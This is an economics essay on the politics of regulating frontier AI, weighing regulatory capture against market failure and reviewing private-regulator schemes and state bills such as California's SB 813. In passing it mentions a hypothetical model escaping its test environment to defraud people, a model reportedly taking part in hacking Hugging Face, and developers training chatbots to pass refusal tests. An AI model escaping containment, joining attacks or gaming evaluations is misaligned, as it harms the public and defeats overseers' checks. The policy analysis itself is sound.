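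A commenter called cousin_it asked why anyone who distrusts governments for thinking only as far as the next election would trust firms that think only as far as the next quarter. Tabarrok answered with his example of the retiring farmer. cousin_it replied that if representatives followed only their own interests, they would obey the highest bidder and democracy would be pointless. That is a good objection to the claim that officials are purely selfish, but the public-choice case does not depend on that claim.

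The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought Kokotajlo's side had paid too little attention to the harm bad regulation could do. Some people put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 80 per cent, and Ngo argued that rules strict enough to satisfy them could themselves cause a catastrophe. Such rules might lead to totalitarian government, or put AI development in the hands of governments that are worse than companies at making AI safe.

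Ngo also distrusts any argument that a terrible policy is worth trying because the alternative is doom. He quoted another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, who advises people who expect doom to avoid making a mess, since humanity's best hope is that they are mistaken. This is good advice if no policy would help much in the world the pessimists expect, but Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points.

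Kokotajlo answered that Ngo's principle would also rule out surgery. He asked Ngo to name a regulation that the pessimists seriously advocate and that has a significant chance of causing a catastrophe. Ngo did not reply in the thread. An answer would have been useful, because the harm from bad regulation depends heavily on the specific regulation.

### How likely does success have to be?

A simple decision rule helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose a regulation brings a benefit B if it works, which has probability q, and does harm H if an interest group captures it. Both B and H are changes from having no regulation. The expected gain is qB − (1 − q)H, so the regulation is worth having if

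q > H/(B + H).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 100 and H, the harm from capture, is 20. Regulation is then worth supporting if its chance of success is above 20/120, or one in six, so someone who expects it to fail four times out of five should still support it. If H is 100, the threshold rises to one in two, and the same person should oppose it. Kokotajlo can therefore expect capture and still favour regulation, provided H is small. His dispute with Ngo is mainly over the size of H.

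H includes only the harm the regulation adds. Governments can build military AI whether or not they regulate companies, as another commenter pointed out, so that danger belongs in H only if regulation makes it worse. Wei Dai, who wrote that he had arguably lived under totalitarianism, thinks AGI itself makes totalitarian rule more likely, and he supports a pause partly to gain time to prevent such rule. If he is right, some regulation would reduce one of the dangers Ngo fears.

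People who agree about what regulation does can also disagree about the bar. Suppose a regulation halves the chance of catastrophe if it works and adds ten percentage points if it fails. For someone who puts the chance at 80 per cent without the regulation, B is 40 and H is 10, so the regulation needs a one-in-five chance of success. For someone who puts it at 10 per cent, B is only 5, so the regulation needs a two-in-three chance. This is why Ngo doubts that the two groups are still natural allies.

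Even a regulation that works has downsides, which reduce B. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, pointed out that delaying AI could mean that people die whom it would have saved. About 0.7 per cent of people die each year, so a one-year pause would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points to benefit people alive today. Kokotajlo accepted this figure for people who care mostly about the present generation. The figure seems high, since it assumes that AGI would end death almost immediately.

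Kokotajlo's proposals show how much the bar can vary. At a minimum, he would make companies tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could develop AGI in secret. They would also have to publish their reasons for believing that their systems have the intended goals and limits. If companies captured these rules, they would file empty reports, which would waste money and might falsely reassure people. If B is 10 and H is 1, the bar is one in eleven.

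His most ambitious proposal is to confine AGI research to a single United Nations project, whose member countries would vote on each major training run. This might prevent a race, but anyone who gained control of the project would control the technology. If B is 100 and H is 300, the project needs a three-in-four chance of working to break even. Ngo's warning is much more persuasive against this proposal than against reporting duties.

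A regulation's design also affects q. Kokotajlo finds a pause attractive partly because it is simple and therefore harder to capture. He fears that rules based on safety tests and precautions would end up restricting everyone except the largest companies, the ones he thinks most need restricting.

### Corruption as the price of a remedy

Economists studied this trade-off long before the argument on LessWrong. Acemoglu and Verdier (2000), in *The Choice between Market Failures and Corruption*, ask when a government should correct a market failure if it has to rely on officials who take bribes.

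In their model, each person either runs a firm or works as an inspector. A firm produces output worth y. Its owner can use a clean technology at a personal cost of e, and if every owner did so, everyone would gain β. Because β is greater than e, it would be best for all owners to use the clean technology, but no owner has a reason to choose it alone. The government can tax polluters only if inspectors identify them, and each inspector is one fewer person producing goods. An inspector can also take a bribe to report a dirty firm as clean, or demand one from a clean firm by threatening to report it as dirty.

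Suppose that y is 9, e is 1 and β is 10. Without a government, everyone pollutes and total welfare is 9. With incorruptible inspectors, the best policy is to employ a quarter of the population as inspectors (each can check only one firm), which raises welfare to 13.5.

Suppose that inspectors are corruptible, that a corrupt one has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, and that a bribe can equal everything the firm has at stake. The government keeps inspectors honest by paying them 7.2, enough that they will not risk their jobs. An owner keeps about 4 on average after taxes and the cost of clean technology. The government also needs more inspectors, about 36 per cent of the population, because with more of them a smaller penalty deters polluters, and a smaller penalty means smaller bribes. Welfare is 11.6, so corruptibility removes more than 40 per cent of the gain from intervention, but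 intervening is still better than leaving the market alone.

It also raises the threshold for intervening. With these numbers, β has to be above 4 to justify honest inspectors and above 6 to justify corruptible ones. A market failure with a β of 5 is therefore real, but only a government with honest inspectors should correct it.

High pay prevents all bribery in this version of the model. Acemoglu and Verdier then assume that some inspectors are much harder to catch than others. Paying enough to keep even these inspectors honest can cost more than it saves, and the best policy is then to tolerate some bribery. They find that this is likely only when corruption is fairly rare and the market failure is important, and they doubt that it applies to the widespread corruption in many developing countries.

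In AI regulation, the bribe may be a future job at an AI company. Raising officials' pay enough to remove that temptation would be expensive, because AI companies can pay far more than a government agency.

### Disorder and dictatorship

Bribery is only one way government power can go wrong. In *The New Comparative Economics*, Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues (2003) compare institutions by two kinds of loss. Disorder is the harm private people and firms do to others, including fraud, accidents and monopoly pricing. Dictatorship is the harm the state and its officials do, such as helping firms keep out competitors. Giving the state more power usually reduces disorder and increases dictatorship, and the efficient institution is the one with the smallest total loss.

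They rank four ways of controlling business by how much power each gives the state. For AI, these could be customers avoiding careless developers, victims suing them, an agency regulating them, and the state owning the laboratories. The figures below are invented. The last column shows the total loss in a country where officials are three times as abusive.

| Method | Disorder | Dictatorship | Total loss | Total with abusive officials |
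|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market discipline | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Lawsuits | 40 | 5 | 45 | 55 |
| Regulation | 20 | 15 | 35 | 65 |
| State ownership | 10 | 50 | 60 | 160 |

Regulation is best in the first country and lawsuits in the second, although both have the same market failure. The best method can also differ between industries. Djankov and colleagues think the case for regulation is strongest where one side of a dispute has far more resources than the other, and see little need to regulate entry into competitive markets. On this view, a rule that protects fraud victims who could never afford to sue a frontier developer is easier to justify than a mandatory licence for every AI start-up.

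They also describe an intermediate method, in which the government writes specific rules and private parties enforce them in court. It is much easier for an investor to prove that a company left out a fact the law required it to disclose than to prove that the company was negligent. A rule requiring AI developers to publish particular test results could work the same way.

Djankov and colleagues take their main historical example from the United States between 1887 and 1917. Americans had previously settled major commercial disputes in court, but railways and other large firms could hire better lawyers than their victims, or bribe the judges. Regulatory agencies then took over much of this work. The agencies' power made them worth capturing, and capture increased. Djankov and colleagues argue that the country was still better off than it would have been with the courts alone.

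Their evidence is the economic and social progress of the period, which is weak support because so much else was changing. But an increase in regulatory capture after a reform does not show that the reform was a mistake, since capture is only possible once an agency exists.

The distinction between disorder and dictatorship also helps estimate H. H is small if developers bribe inspectors to ignore a safety rule, but it can be large if officials use the rule to shut out a safer competitor.

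### Does political competition limit the damage?

Some economists think politics itself keeps H down. *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) models politics as a contest between groups that want favours and the taxpayers who pay for them. The more a favour wastes, the less its recipients gain for each dollar taxpayers lose. Waste therefore weakens the recipients' incentive to lobby and strengthens the taxpayers' incentive to resist.

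Suppose two AI rules would each bring established developers 100, but one would cost the public 110 and the other 200. The developers would lobby equally hard for either, while the public would fight the second rule harder. Correcting a market failure has an advantage in this contest because it creates gains instead of waste. Becker could therefore use one theory to explain why governments sometimes correct market failures and sometimes favour the powerful.

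The American oil quotas that Stigler described are an awkward case for Becker's theory, because they became law despite being so wasteful. The theory allows for this, since the outcome also depends on how efficiently each group exerts pressure, and millions of consumers are hard to organise. Foreigners and future generations exert almost no pressure.

In *Why Democracies Produce Efficient Results*, Wittman (1989) goes further and argues that democratic markets work as well as economic ones. He thinks earlier writers greatly exaggerated how little voters know and how freely politicians can ignore them. Kokotajlo concedes that government often fails, while Wittman denies that it fails as often as public-choice economists believe.

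Caplan's work on voters' systematic mistakes is a serious problem for Wittman, because politicians who compete to please mistaken voters will offer the wrong policy. Elections also work best when voters can see the results of a policy and punish whoever chose it. Voters may be able to do this with AI fraud, which is common and visible, but they can't judge a safeguard against a catastrophe by its results until it has failed. The case for regulating AI is therefore safer if it doesn't depend on Wittman being right.

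### Degrees of capture

The break-even rule treats capture as all or nothing. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think this is a common mistake. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they call capture strong if the public would be better off scrapping or completely replacing the regulation, and weak if the regulation still does more good than harm.

Suppose a regulation would bring benefits of 100 at a cost of 40, for a net benefit of 60. If industry influence reduces the net benefit by 30, the public still gains 30, and the capture is weak. If it reduces the net benefit by 80, the public loses 20, and the capture is strong. In the break-even rule, weak capture makes H negative because the captured regulation is still better than none. A regulation that could suffer only weak capture would therefore be worth having no matter how likely capture was.

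In the book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter suggest that weak capture is common and strong capture is rare. They also argue that industries now more often try to weaken regulations than to use them against competitors. Weakening a regulation usually moves society back towards having no regulation, so H will tend to be small if this pattern holds for AI.

Carpenter and Moss support their view partly by raising the standard of proof for capture. They want a researcher who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately helped to cause the shift. Showing that the industry benefited isn't enough, since almost every policy benefits somebody.

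Many famous claims of capture do not meet this standard. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to see things the railways' way. Scholars have often cited his letter as evidence of capture, but it only records a prediction. Researchers long believed that established broadcasters had captured the Federal Radio Commission when it refused to open more of the radio spectrum in 1927. Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that broadcasters had improperly influenced the commission, and every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

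This standard is right for accusing an agency of capture, but it is too strict for estimating q. Carpenter and Moss admit that it may miss some real cases, and a regulation can do harm without anybody capturing it. Ngo fears that governments would be less competent than companies at making AI safe, which could be true without any scheming by industry. Anyone using the break-even rule should therefore count every way a regulation might fail, whether or not a researcher could prove intent.

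In the same book, the political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that regulators of complex industries may need specialised information that only the companies have, so their decisions can favour industry even when they are trying to serve the public. He argues that such regulation may still be better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Frontier AI seems to be such an industry, since developers know far more about their models than any agency does.

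### Does the ideal regulator come back in?

A public-choice economist could object that these arguments drop the assumption of an ideal regulator within the agency but still assume one in charge of it. Acemoglu and Verdier explicitly assume throughout that the government maximises social surplus and seeks no rents for itself, so only its inspectors are corruptible. An honest government still has to set the inspectors' pay, decide how much bribery to tolerate and leave the smaller market failures alone. A self-serving government might also employ many well-paid officials, so a citizen could not easily distinguish it from an honest one.

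The objection is correct about that model. The model proves that corruption is compatible with good policy, but not that any actual government has struck the right balance.

The break-even rule does not depend on the same assumption, because the government does not have to apply it. A voter, a campaigner or a single legislator can use it to decide whether to support a particular bill. The motives of others who vote for the bill do not matter to that decision, as long as the resulting law is likely enough to do good. The rule also does not require society to have a single ranking of outcomes, since each person can use their own estimates of B and H.

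Supporters are again assuming an ideal regulator, however, if they estimate q for the bill they would like instead of the law they are likely to get. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the legislature passes a safety bill without rewriting it for the industry's benefit, and a 50 per cent chance that the agency then runs it well. The chance of success is only 30 per cent, which is above a threshold of one in six but below a threshold of one in two. Kokotajlo seems aware of this danger, since he favours only regulation that would work "if implemented well" and says he is very concerned about that condition.

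The case for regulation therefore has to be made one bill at a time, and details that have little to do with safety can decide the result. For example, of the two versions of the FRONTIER Act, only the original would override stricter state laws. Suppose the state rules at stake are worth 30, a working federal scheme would be worth 100 with or without them, and a captured scheme would achieve nothing and cost 5. These numbers are invented, and they ignore what companies would save by following a single standard.

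Either version gains 70 over the present state laws if it works. If the federal scheme fails under the original version, the state rules are lost too, so H is 35 and the bill needs a one-in-three chance of success to be worth passing. If the state rules stay in place, H is 5 and the required chance falls to one in fifteen. A legislator who expects the federal scheme to succeed one time in five should therefore vote against the original version and for the one that keeps the state rules.

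## The case for changing who regulates and under what rules

The break-even rule takes a bill's chance of working as given, but its drafters can change that chance. Some economists and lawyers therefore treat the regulator's incentives as part of the bill's design. They accept that officials respond to rewards and pressure, and they want the law to settle who regulates AI, who pays the regulator and how much discretion it has before giving anyone new powers. They disagree about whether a government agency should do most of the regulating.

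### A race against the industry's growing power

In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) describes regulating a new industry as a race. If officials already knew the right rules for AI, they could impose them while the industry was small. But they have to learn what the right rules are, and by the time they do, the industry may be strong enough to block those rules.

Callander agrees with Gans that society learns about AI's effects mostly by using it. He adds that a government's ability to withdraw AI shrinks over time, because the growth that reveals the harm also gives the industry political power.

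If that is right, slowing the industry down may help less than it seems. Suppose officials will understand which rules are needed once the industry's yearly revenue reaches $200 billion, but companies will be able to block any rule they dislike once it reaches $150 billion. Halving the growth rate postpones both dates, but companies still gain the power to block rules before officials know which ones are needed. The government has to either learn more while the industry is small, perhaps through limited trials like those that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, or weaken the link between revenue and political power, which is Callander's focus.

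He traces an interest group's power to the votes it can deliver, and names four sources: numbers, message, money and coverage. Numbers are the votes of people who work in the industry and its supply chain. Message is how sympathetic the public is to the group. Money pays for campaigns (cryptocurrency companies became the largest political donors in the 2024 American elections). Coverage is where the group's votes are, and it matters because electoral systems give some places more weight than others. A developer with a few thousand staff in San Francisco may have plenty of money but poor coverage. If it also builds data centres in 30 states, many more legislators have a reason to listen to it.

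Political power can also lock in an early technology. The first companies in a market are usually the first to build political connections, and they can lobby for standards that fit their own technical approach. Suppose an early developer's safety method works only on models that it runs on its own servers. If the law requires that method, a rival cannot sell an equally safe model that customers run themselves. A rival that foresees this will copy the early developer's approach, and nobody will find out whether the alternative was better. Early technologies can persist for other reasons, such as the skill their makers gain with practice. That kind of lock-in has some benefit, but Callander sees none in political lock-in.

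One of Callander's two remedies is to shield AI regulation from politics by giving it to an independent agency. Congress can overrule an agency by passing a law, but most laws need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so an industry backed by only a bare majority of senators would usually fail. Callander admits that the industry might capture the agency instead. He thinks a new agency dedicated to AI would be harder to capture, and suggests that American finance might look different if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s. A more modest option is to assign AI to one existing agency early on, so that companies can't shop around for the friendliest one. Congress could also decide in advance whether lawyers, economists or engineers should run the agency.

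The bureau's later history suggests that this protection is fairly weak. The bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, which protects it from Congress's annual budget decisions. But in 2025 Congress nearly halved the amount it could draw, using a budget procedure that is exempt from the filibuster.

Callander's other remedy is to shape the industry so that no company combines all the sources of political power. A law could separate the businesses with the most money from those that employ many people and have a popular message, for example by keeping model developers out of the market for applications. Callander hopes that these companies would oppose each other in politics, and that their lobbying would give officials better information.

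There are reasons to doubt this. Callander's own work with Li, which he cites, finds that more market competition makes it harder for officials to learn what developers know about possible harms. Rival companies can also want the same policies. Five developers might all lobby against the same liability law, and Olson's theory implies that such a small group could easily organise.

Both remedies require a legislature that wants to serve the public and can still act. This is a weaker assumption than the one behind the ideal regulator, because the legislature's good intentions need to last only long enough to pass a law.

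### A market for regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose moving much of the work of regulation out of government, a scheme they first put forward in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.

Hadfield and Clark want to solve two problems together. The first is the technical deficit: legislatures and agencies lack the expertise to turn a broad aim, such as making AI safe, into technical requirements that keep up with the technology. The second is the democratic deficit. Companies have the expertise, but if they write the standards, they also decide how much risk everyone else should bear, even though nobody elected them.

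In a regulatory market, the government first chooses an outcome, which can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. Private organisations then develop ways to achieve it and apply for a licence to act as regulators. The law requires every company in the industry to hire one of these private regulators, which can set requirements, monitor the company and, with the government's authorisation, fine it. Companies may switch regulators. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that falls short.

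Hadfield and Clark apply this to the danger that a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company, whose staff attack a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would license companies whose tests justify "high confidence" that a model gives terrorists no significant help. The group would raise its requirements as testing improved.

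Private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency, but not on leniency, because each must achieve the outcome the government has set. The scheme therefore depends on the government being able to measure that outcome. A government can count car accidents, but it can't judge a regulator by the number of biological attacks, since the aim is that none happen. Experts would have to assess the tests instead, which requires much of the knowledge the government was supposed to lack. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to.

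The case for private regulators also depends on how many companies there are. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. But if an industry has only five frontier developers, the government would have no fewer organisations to oversee. Hadfield and Clark also accept that two or three developers could hardly support several competing regulators. Private regulation seems better suited to products like recruitment software, which many companies make and whose results a government can measure, than to frontier AI.

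A private regulator could find more customers by working in several countries. Each government would license only the regulators it trusted, and a developer could satisfy several governments by hiring one regulator that they all accepted. This would make it cheaper to comply with different national rules, but it would not give any government a reason to care about harm abroad.

### Certification in return for legal protection

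*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adapts the idea into a voluntary scheme, partly because Ball expects a central AI agency to be vulnerable to capture. He thinks technology companies are only part of the danger, since in recent decades they have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. He is also concerned about those who could lose business to AI, including teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies, because they include some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics.

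A single agency with broad authority over AI would give groups that want to hold AI back a single place to lobby. A profession might ask it to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball cites a Nevada bill as an example. He accepts that these groups have a right to defend their interests, but he wants legislatures to settle such conflicts openly instead of passing them to an agency that is supposed to be technical.

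The danger is plausible, but private regulators are not the only protection against it. Under Ball's scheme, a government commission would still license them, and the professions could lobby that commission too. Ball protects the commission mainly by limiting it to judging whether a private regulator is technically able to prevent physical injury and loss of property, with no general power to make rules. A legislature could put similar limits on an ordinary agency, so his argument supports a narrow mandate more clearly than it supports private regulation.

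Under his proposal, each licensed private regulator publishes standards for safety and security. A developer can apply to any licensed regulator for certification, and that regulator audits it once a year. In return, the developer gets a safe harbour from tort liability (the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed) when someone else misuses its model. The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private regulator can withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards. The commission reviews the private regulators periodically and can revoke their licences.

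Victims could still sue over harms that do not involve misuse by a customer. If a model escaped from its developer's test environment and began defrauding people, the developer would be liable. For misuse, Ball compares AI to the telephone network. A fraudster may use the telephone to cheat thousands of people, but the victims can't sue the phone company. He also argues that lawsuits are a bad way to set standards for a new technology. Judges and juries without expertise would set the first standards, based on whichever cases reached them. Also, only about half the money awarded in tort cases goes to the victims.

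The safe harbour makes the quality of private regulators much more important. In the release example with 100 households, full liability added an expected cost of 50 per licence and kept the harmful algorithm off the market. If all of that harm came from misuse, the safe harbour would remove this cost, and the developer would again expect to gain 9.5 from each licence. Only the private regulator's standards could then prevent the release. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill with a similar shield, objects more generally that immunity weakens the incentive to take care and leaves injured people to bear the loss.

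The offer is also least attractive where the danger is greatest, because a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe gains little from protection against its full cost. Such a developer would join mainly to avoid ordinary lawsuits. Ball suggests that a legislature could limit the safe harbour to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Developers would then remain liable for large disasters, though they still could not pay for the very largest.

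### Overseeing the private regulators

In both schemes, developers choose private regulators and usually pay them, so a regulator can attract customers by being lenient. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that graded their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark emphasise that the law had shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes and that no government body formally oversaw them.

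Their other cautionary example is Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems, and government inspectors had reported before the crashes that the agency's oversight was inadequate. Hadfield and Clark conclude that private regulation works only if the government is willing to pay for proper supervision and to punish regulators that fail, but their scheme cannot make the government willing.

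Ball proposes a collective penalty to prevent a race to the bottom. If a private regulator loses its licence, all the developers it has certified lose their safe harbour, including those that did nothing wrong. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator with a reputation for leniency.

Whether this works depends on how likely developers think the penalty is. Suppose a strict regulator costs a developer 10 more each year than a lenient one, and losing the safe harbour would cost 100. The developer will choose the strict regulator only if it thinks the lenient one has more than a 10 per cent chance of losing its licence in a year. That chance may fall as more developers join the lenient regulator, because revoking the licence would expose all of them to lawsuits at once, and the commission might not dare to do that to most of an industry.

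In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use game theory to study how the government could reward private regulators for doing their job well. In their model, developers race to bring a new AI capability to market, and skipping safety work makes them faster. A private regulator can pay for good tests, which catch an unsafe developer 60 per cent of the time in the main example, or save the money and catch nobody. Developers see what the regulator has chosen before deciding how careful to be. Over time, regulators and developers tend to copy whichever of their peers are doing best.

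Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch fails to keep developers safe. Good tests cost a regulator 1. If developers respond by behaving safely, the regulator catches nobody, collects no bounty and loses 1, while a lax regulator loses nothing. Regulators therefore stop investing in tests, and developers go back to taking risks.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying all regulators, but taking the money back from any that miss an unsafe developer. With a payment of 1.2, a thorough regulator whose clients respond by behaving safely keeps 0.2 after paying for its tests, while a lax regulator whose clients take risks gets nothing. In the model, many regulators then invest in testing, and developers become safer where society would want them to be. However, some regulators still become complacent when developers seem safe, and the scheme slows some work that was not very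 risky. Even so, Bova and colleagues find that, when the size of the risk is uncertain, the scheme balances safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation does.

This result assumes that the government eventually discovers what a lax regulator missed. If it discovers only a share d of these failures, a lax regulator keeps 1.2 × (1 − d) on average, and thorough testing is worthwhile only when d is above five-sixths. Raising the payment to 5 lowers the threshold to one-fifth but costs the government much more. Either way, the government needs inspectors who can find problems that private regulators did not report.

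The model also matches each developer with a regulator, and its payoffs leave out the extra customers a lenient regulator might attract. It can therefore show whether regulators will invest in good tests, but not whether developers will look for regulators with bad ones, which was the main danger with credit ratings.

Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, cite a more encouraging precedent, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA is evidence that a government can delegate regulation to a private body and supervise it. But brokers generally have no rival organisation to switch to, so FINRA is not evidence that several such bodies should compete for the companies they regulate.

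### What happened to the bills

American states began turning these ideas into bills in 2025, and most of the bills have been weaker than the ideas' advocates wanted. California's SB 813 changed the most. Its spring 2025 version would have had the state attorney general designate private certifiers. A developer sued over an injury could have defended itself by showing that its model was certified, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

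The Senate Judiciary Committee found several weaknesses in that version. The attorney general had to consider whether certifiers were independent of the AI industry, but the bill set no threshold for independence and let certifiers audit their own independence. The bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal, and Andrew Freedman, Hadfield's co-author on the FINRA comparison, runs it. People at Fathom may sincerely believe in private regulation, but behavioural symmetry requires treating would-be private regulators with the same suspicion as officials and developers.

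The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California both opposed the bill. The successive versions on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators removed the legal protection in stages. They first replaced the full defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove, and later removed the presumption. They also added a new state commission and then dropped it.

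Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an existing state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations. Developers do not have to hire one. If somebody sues a developer, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. CIO Dive reported that Newsom also signed a companion law, AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors.

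California therefore kept the private verifiers but removed the main benefit that Ball expected to attract developers, and it did not add the legal compulsion that Hadfield and Clark rely on. Some developers may still want an audit to reassure customers or a jury, but those that most need one have the least reason to volunteer.

Illinois requires third-party audits of AI developers, and in July 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the state's new law as the only AI law in the country to do so. The law sets conditions on auditors' independence and experience, but Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the profession the law relies on does not exist yet. If only a few organisations can do the work, developers will have little chance to shop around for an auditor, but the state will also struggle to replace a bad one.

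Other states have been more cautious. Virginia's law only orders a study of independent verification, though Fathom (2026) welcomed it as a landmark. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme. An Ohio bill would give developers the presumption of reasonable care that California dropped. The FRONTIER Act's private assessors are a federal version of the same idea.

Money is already a problem for independent testing. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the hacking of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. One of OpenAI's models had taken part in the attack. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI provided for free. This does not show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but an organisation that cannot afford such access depends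 on the goodwill of the company it is investigating.

SB 813 deals with part of this problem. Verifiers may charge developers the market rate but may not accept a fee that depends on the result, so a developer can't offer to pay more for a favourable report. Verifiers must also report relevant changes in their funding each year. But a developer can still hire a different verifier the next year, which gives its current one a reason to please it.

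### Rules that are harder to bend

A legislature can reduce the rewards of capture with simpler measures, whether it uses private regulators or an ordinary agency. It could charge every large developer a levy and let the agency use the money to hire auditors and assign them to developers. An auditor would then have no reason to please the company it was auditing. An agency captured by the industry could still reward leniency, so assigning auditors at random would be safer than letting officials choose.

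A levy could also protect the agency's budget. Ball notes that both parties in Congress have often supported export controls on advanced chips, but the agency that enforces them lacks the money to enforce them properly and works with outdated computer systems. With a levy fixed by law, the agency would not need a new decision from Congress every year. Congress could still change the law, as the cut to the consumer bureau's funding shows.

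Disclosure duties give officials less to offer companies in exchange for favours than licensing does, because the power to grant or refuse a licence is valuable to a company. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a document explaining how they apply safety standards to their models. An official who only checks that such a document has been published has much less to offer, and anyone can see if a favoured company has not published it.

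Companies can respond with empty documents, as they could under Kokotajlo's reporting duties, and they will want to keep some information secret, sometimes for good reasons. SB 813 has a useful safeguard for verifiers' reports. Verifiers may remove trade secrets or security details, but they generally have to describe what they removed and why, and they must keep the complete version for five years. A later investigator could check whether the secrecy was justified.

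Bright-line rules are harder for officials to bend because they leave little to judgement. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for chatbots that uses two lists of test questions. A chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. An official would have trouble passing a chatbot that refused only 80 per cent of the questions it should refuse. If the rule instead required "adequate precautions", the official could call almost anything adequate.

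But this clarity also lets a developer train its chatbot on similar questions without making it much safer. Bright-line rules can also go out of date. Ball points out that many legal thresholds for advanced AI did not cover the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from further training after the initial stage. He would identify frontier developers by characteristics of the company instead of the model, since companies change more slowly.

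Clear rules also don't stop an industry from influencing where the legislature draws the line. The truck weight limits in Texas and Louisiana that Stigler studied were clear, and they still protected the railways. Clear rules are most useful when the legislature is more trustworthy than the officials who enforce the law. If the industry has more influence over the legislature than over the officials, an independent agency with some discretion may do better.

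A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. This can weaken the lock-in that Callander describes, because companies that benefit from an outdated standard have to persuade the legislature to renew it. But if he is also right that the industry's power grows over time, companies that were too weak to stop a safety rule from passing might later be strong enough to block its renewal.

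The choice of what expires is therefore important. In the original SB 813, a certifier's designation expired after three years, and the certifier had to apply again. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. If nobody acted, the certifier would lose its authority and the states would regain theirs, so whoever wanted to keep the designation or the override would have to win a new decision.

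## How far organised interests bend AI policy

Levies, sunset clauses and randomly assigned auditors can all protect a regulator from organised pressure. Each has drawbacks, and whether a legislature should accept them depends on how strong the pressure is. Public-choice economists give good reasons to expect some bias in officials, but those reasons don't show how large it is.

Economists have estimated the size of this bias for trade policy, where they can compare many industries in the same country. The evidence on AI is thinner and consists mainly of interviews, news reports and the results of one expensive election.

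### Putting a number on the motive assumption

In the model of Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*, industries bid for protection from imports by offering politicians campaign support. Politicians care about the contributions they collect, but they also care about voters' welfare. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in a paper also called *Protection for Sale*, write the government's aim as

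G = βW + (1 − β)C,

where W is total welfare, C is total contributions and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 1, the government is a welfare maximiser. If β is 0, it cares only about contributions.

An industry will pay up to what a tariff is worth to its owners. The government therefore ends up acting as if it gave some extra weight to the welfare of people whom a lobby represents. For an industry with a lobby, the resulting tariff t (as a fraction of the world price) satisfies

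t/(1 + t) = [(1 − α) / (β/(1 − β) + α)] × (z/e).

Here α is the share of the population that has a lobby, z is the industry's domestic output divided by imports, and e measures how strongly imports respond to price. A large domestic industry gains more from a higher price, so it gets a higher tariff. A tariff wastes more when imports respond strongly to price, so the government is less willing to grant one.

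The tariff is very sensitive to β. Suppose half the population has a lobby, the industry produces five times as much as the country imports, and e is 2. The tariff would be about 38 per cent with a β of 0.8 and under 3 per cent with a β of 0.98.

Goldberg and Maggi estimated β from the import barriers that protected 107 American manufacturing industries in 1983. They used quotas, anti-dumping duties and similar measures instead of ordinary tariffs, because governments negotiate tariffs with each other and the model describes a government acting alone. They estimated β at about 0.98 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.97 to 0.99), which implies that the government gave welfare about 49 times as much weight as contributions.

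They called this surprising, but the barriers covered only about 13 per cent of an industry's imports on average, and in the model a government that cared much about contributions would have sold far more protection. Even so, Goldberg and Maggi could reject the hypothesis that the government was a pure welfare maximiser, because protection followed a different pattern in industries with lobbies than in those without. A government that cared only about welfare would have had no reason to allow this difference.

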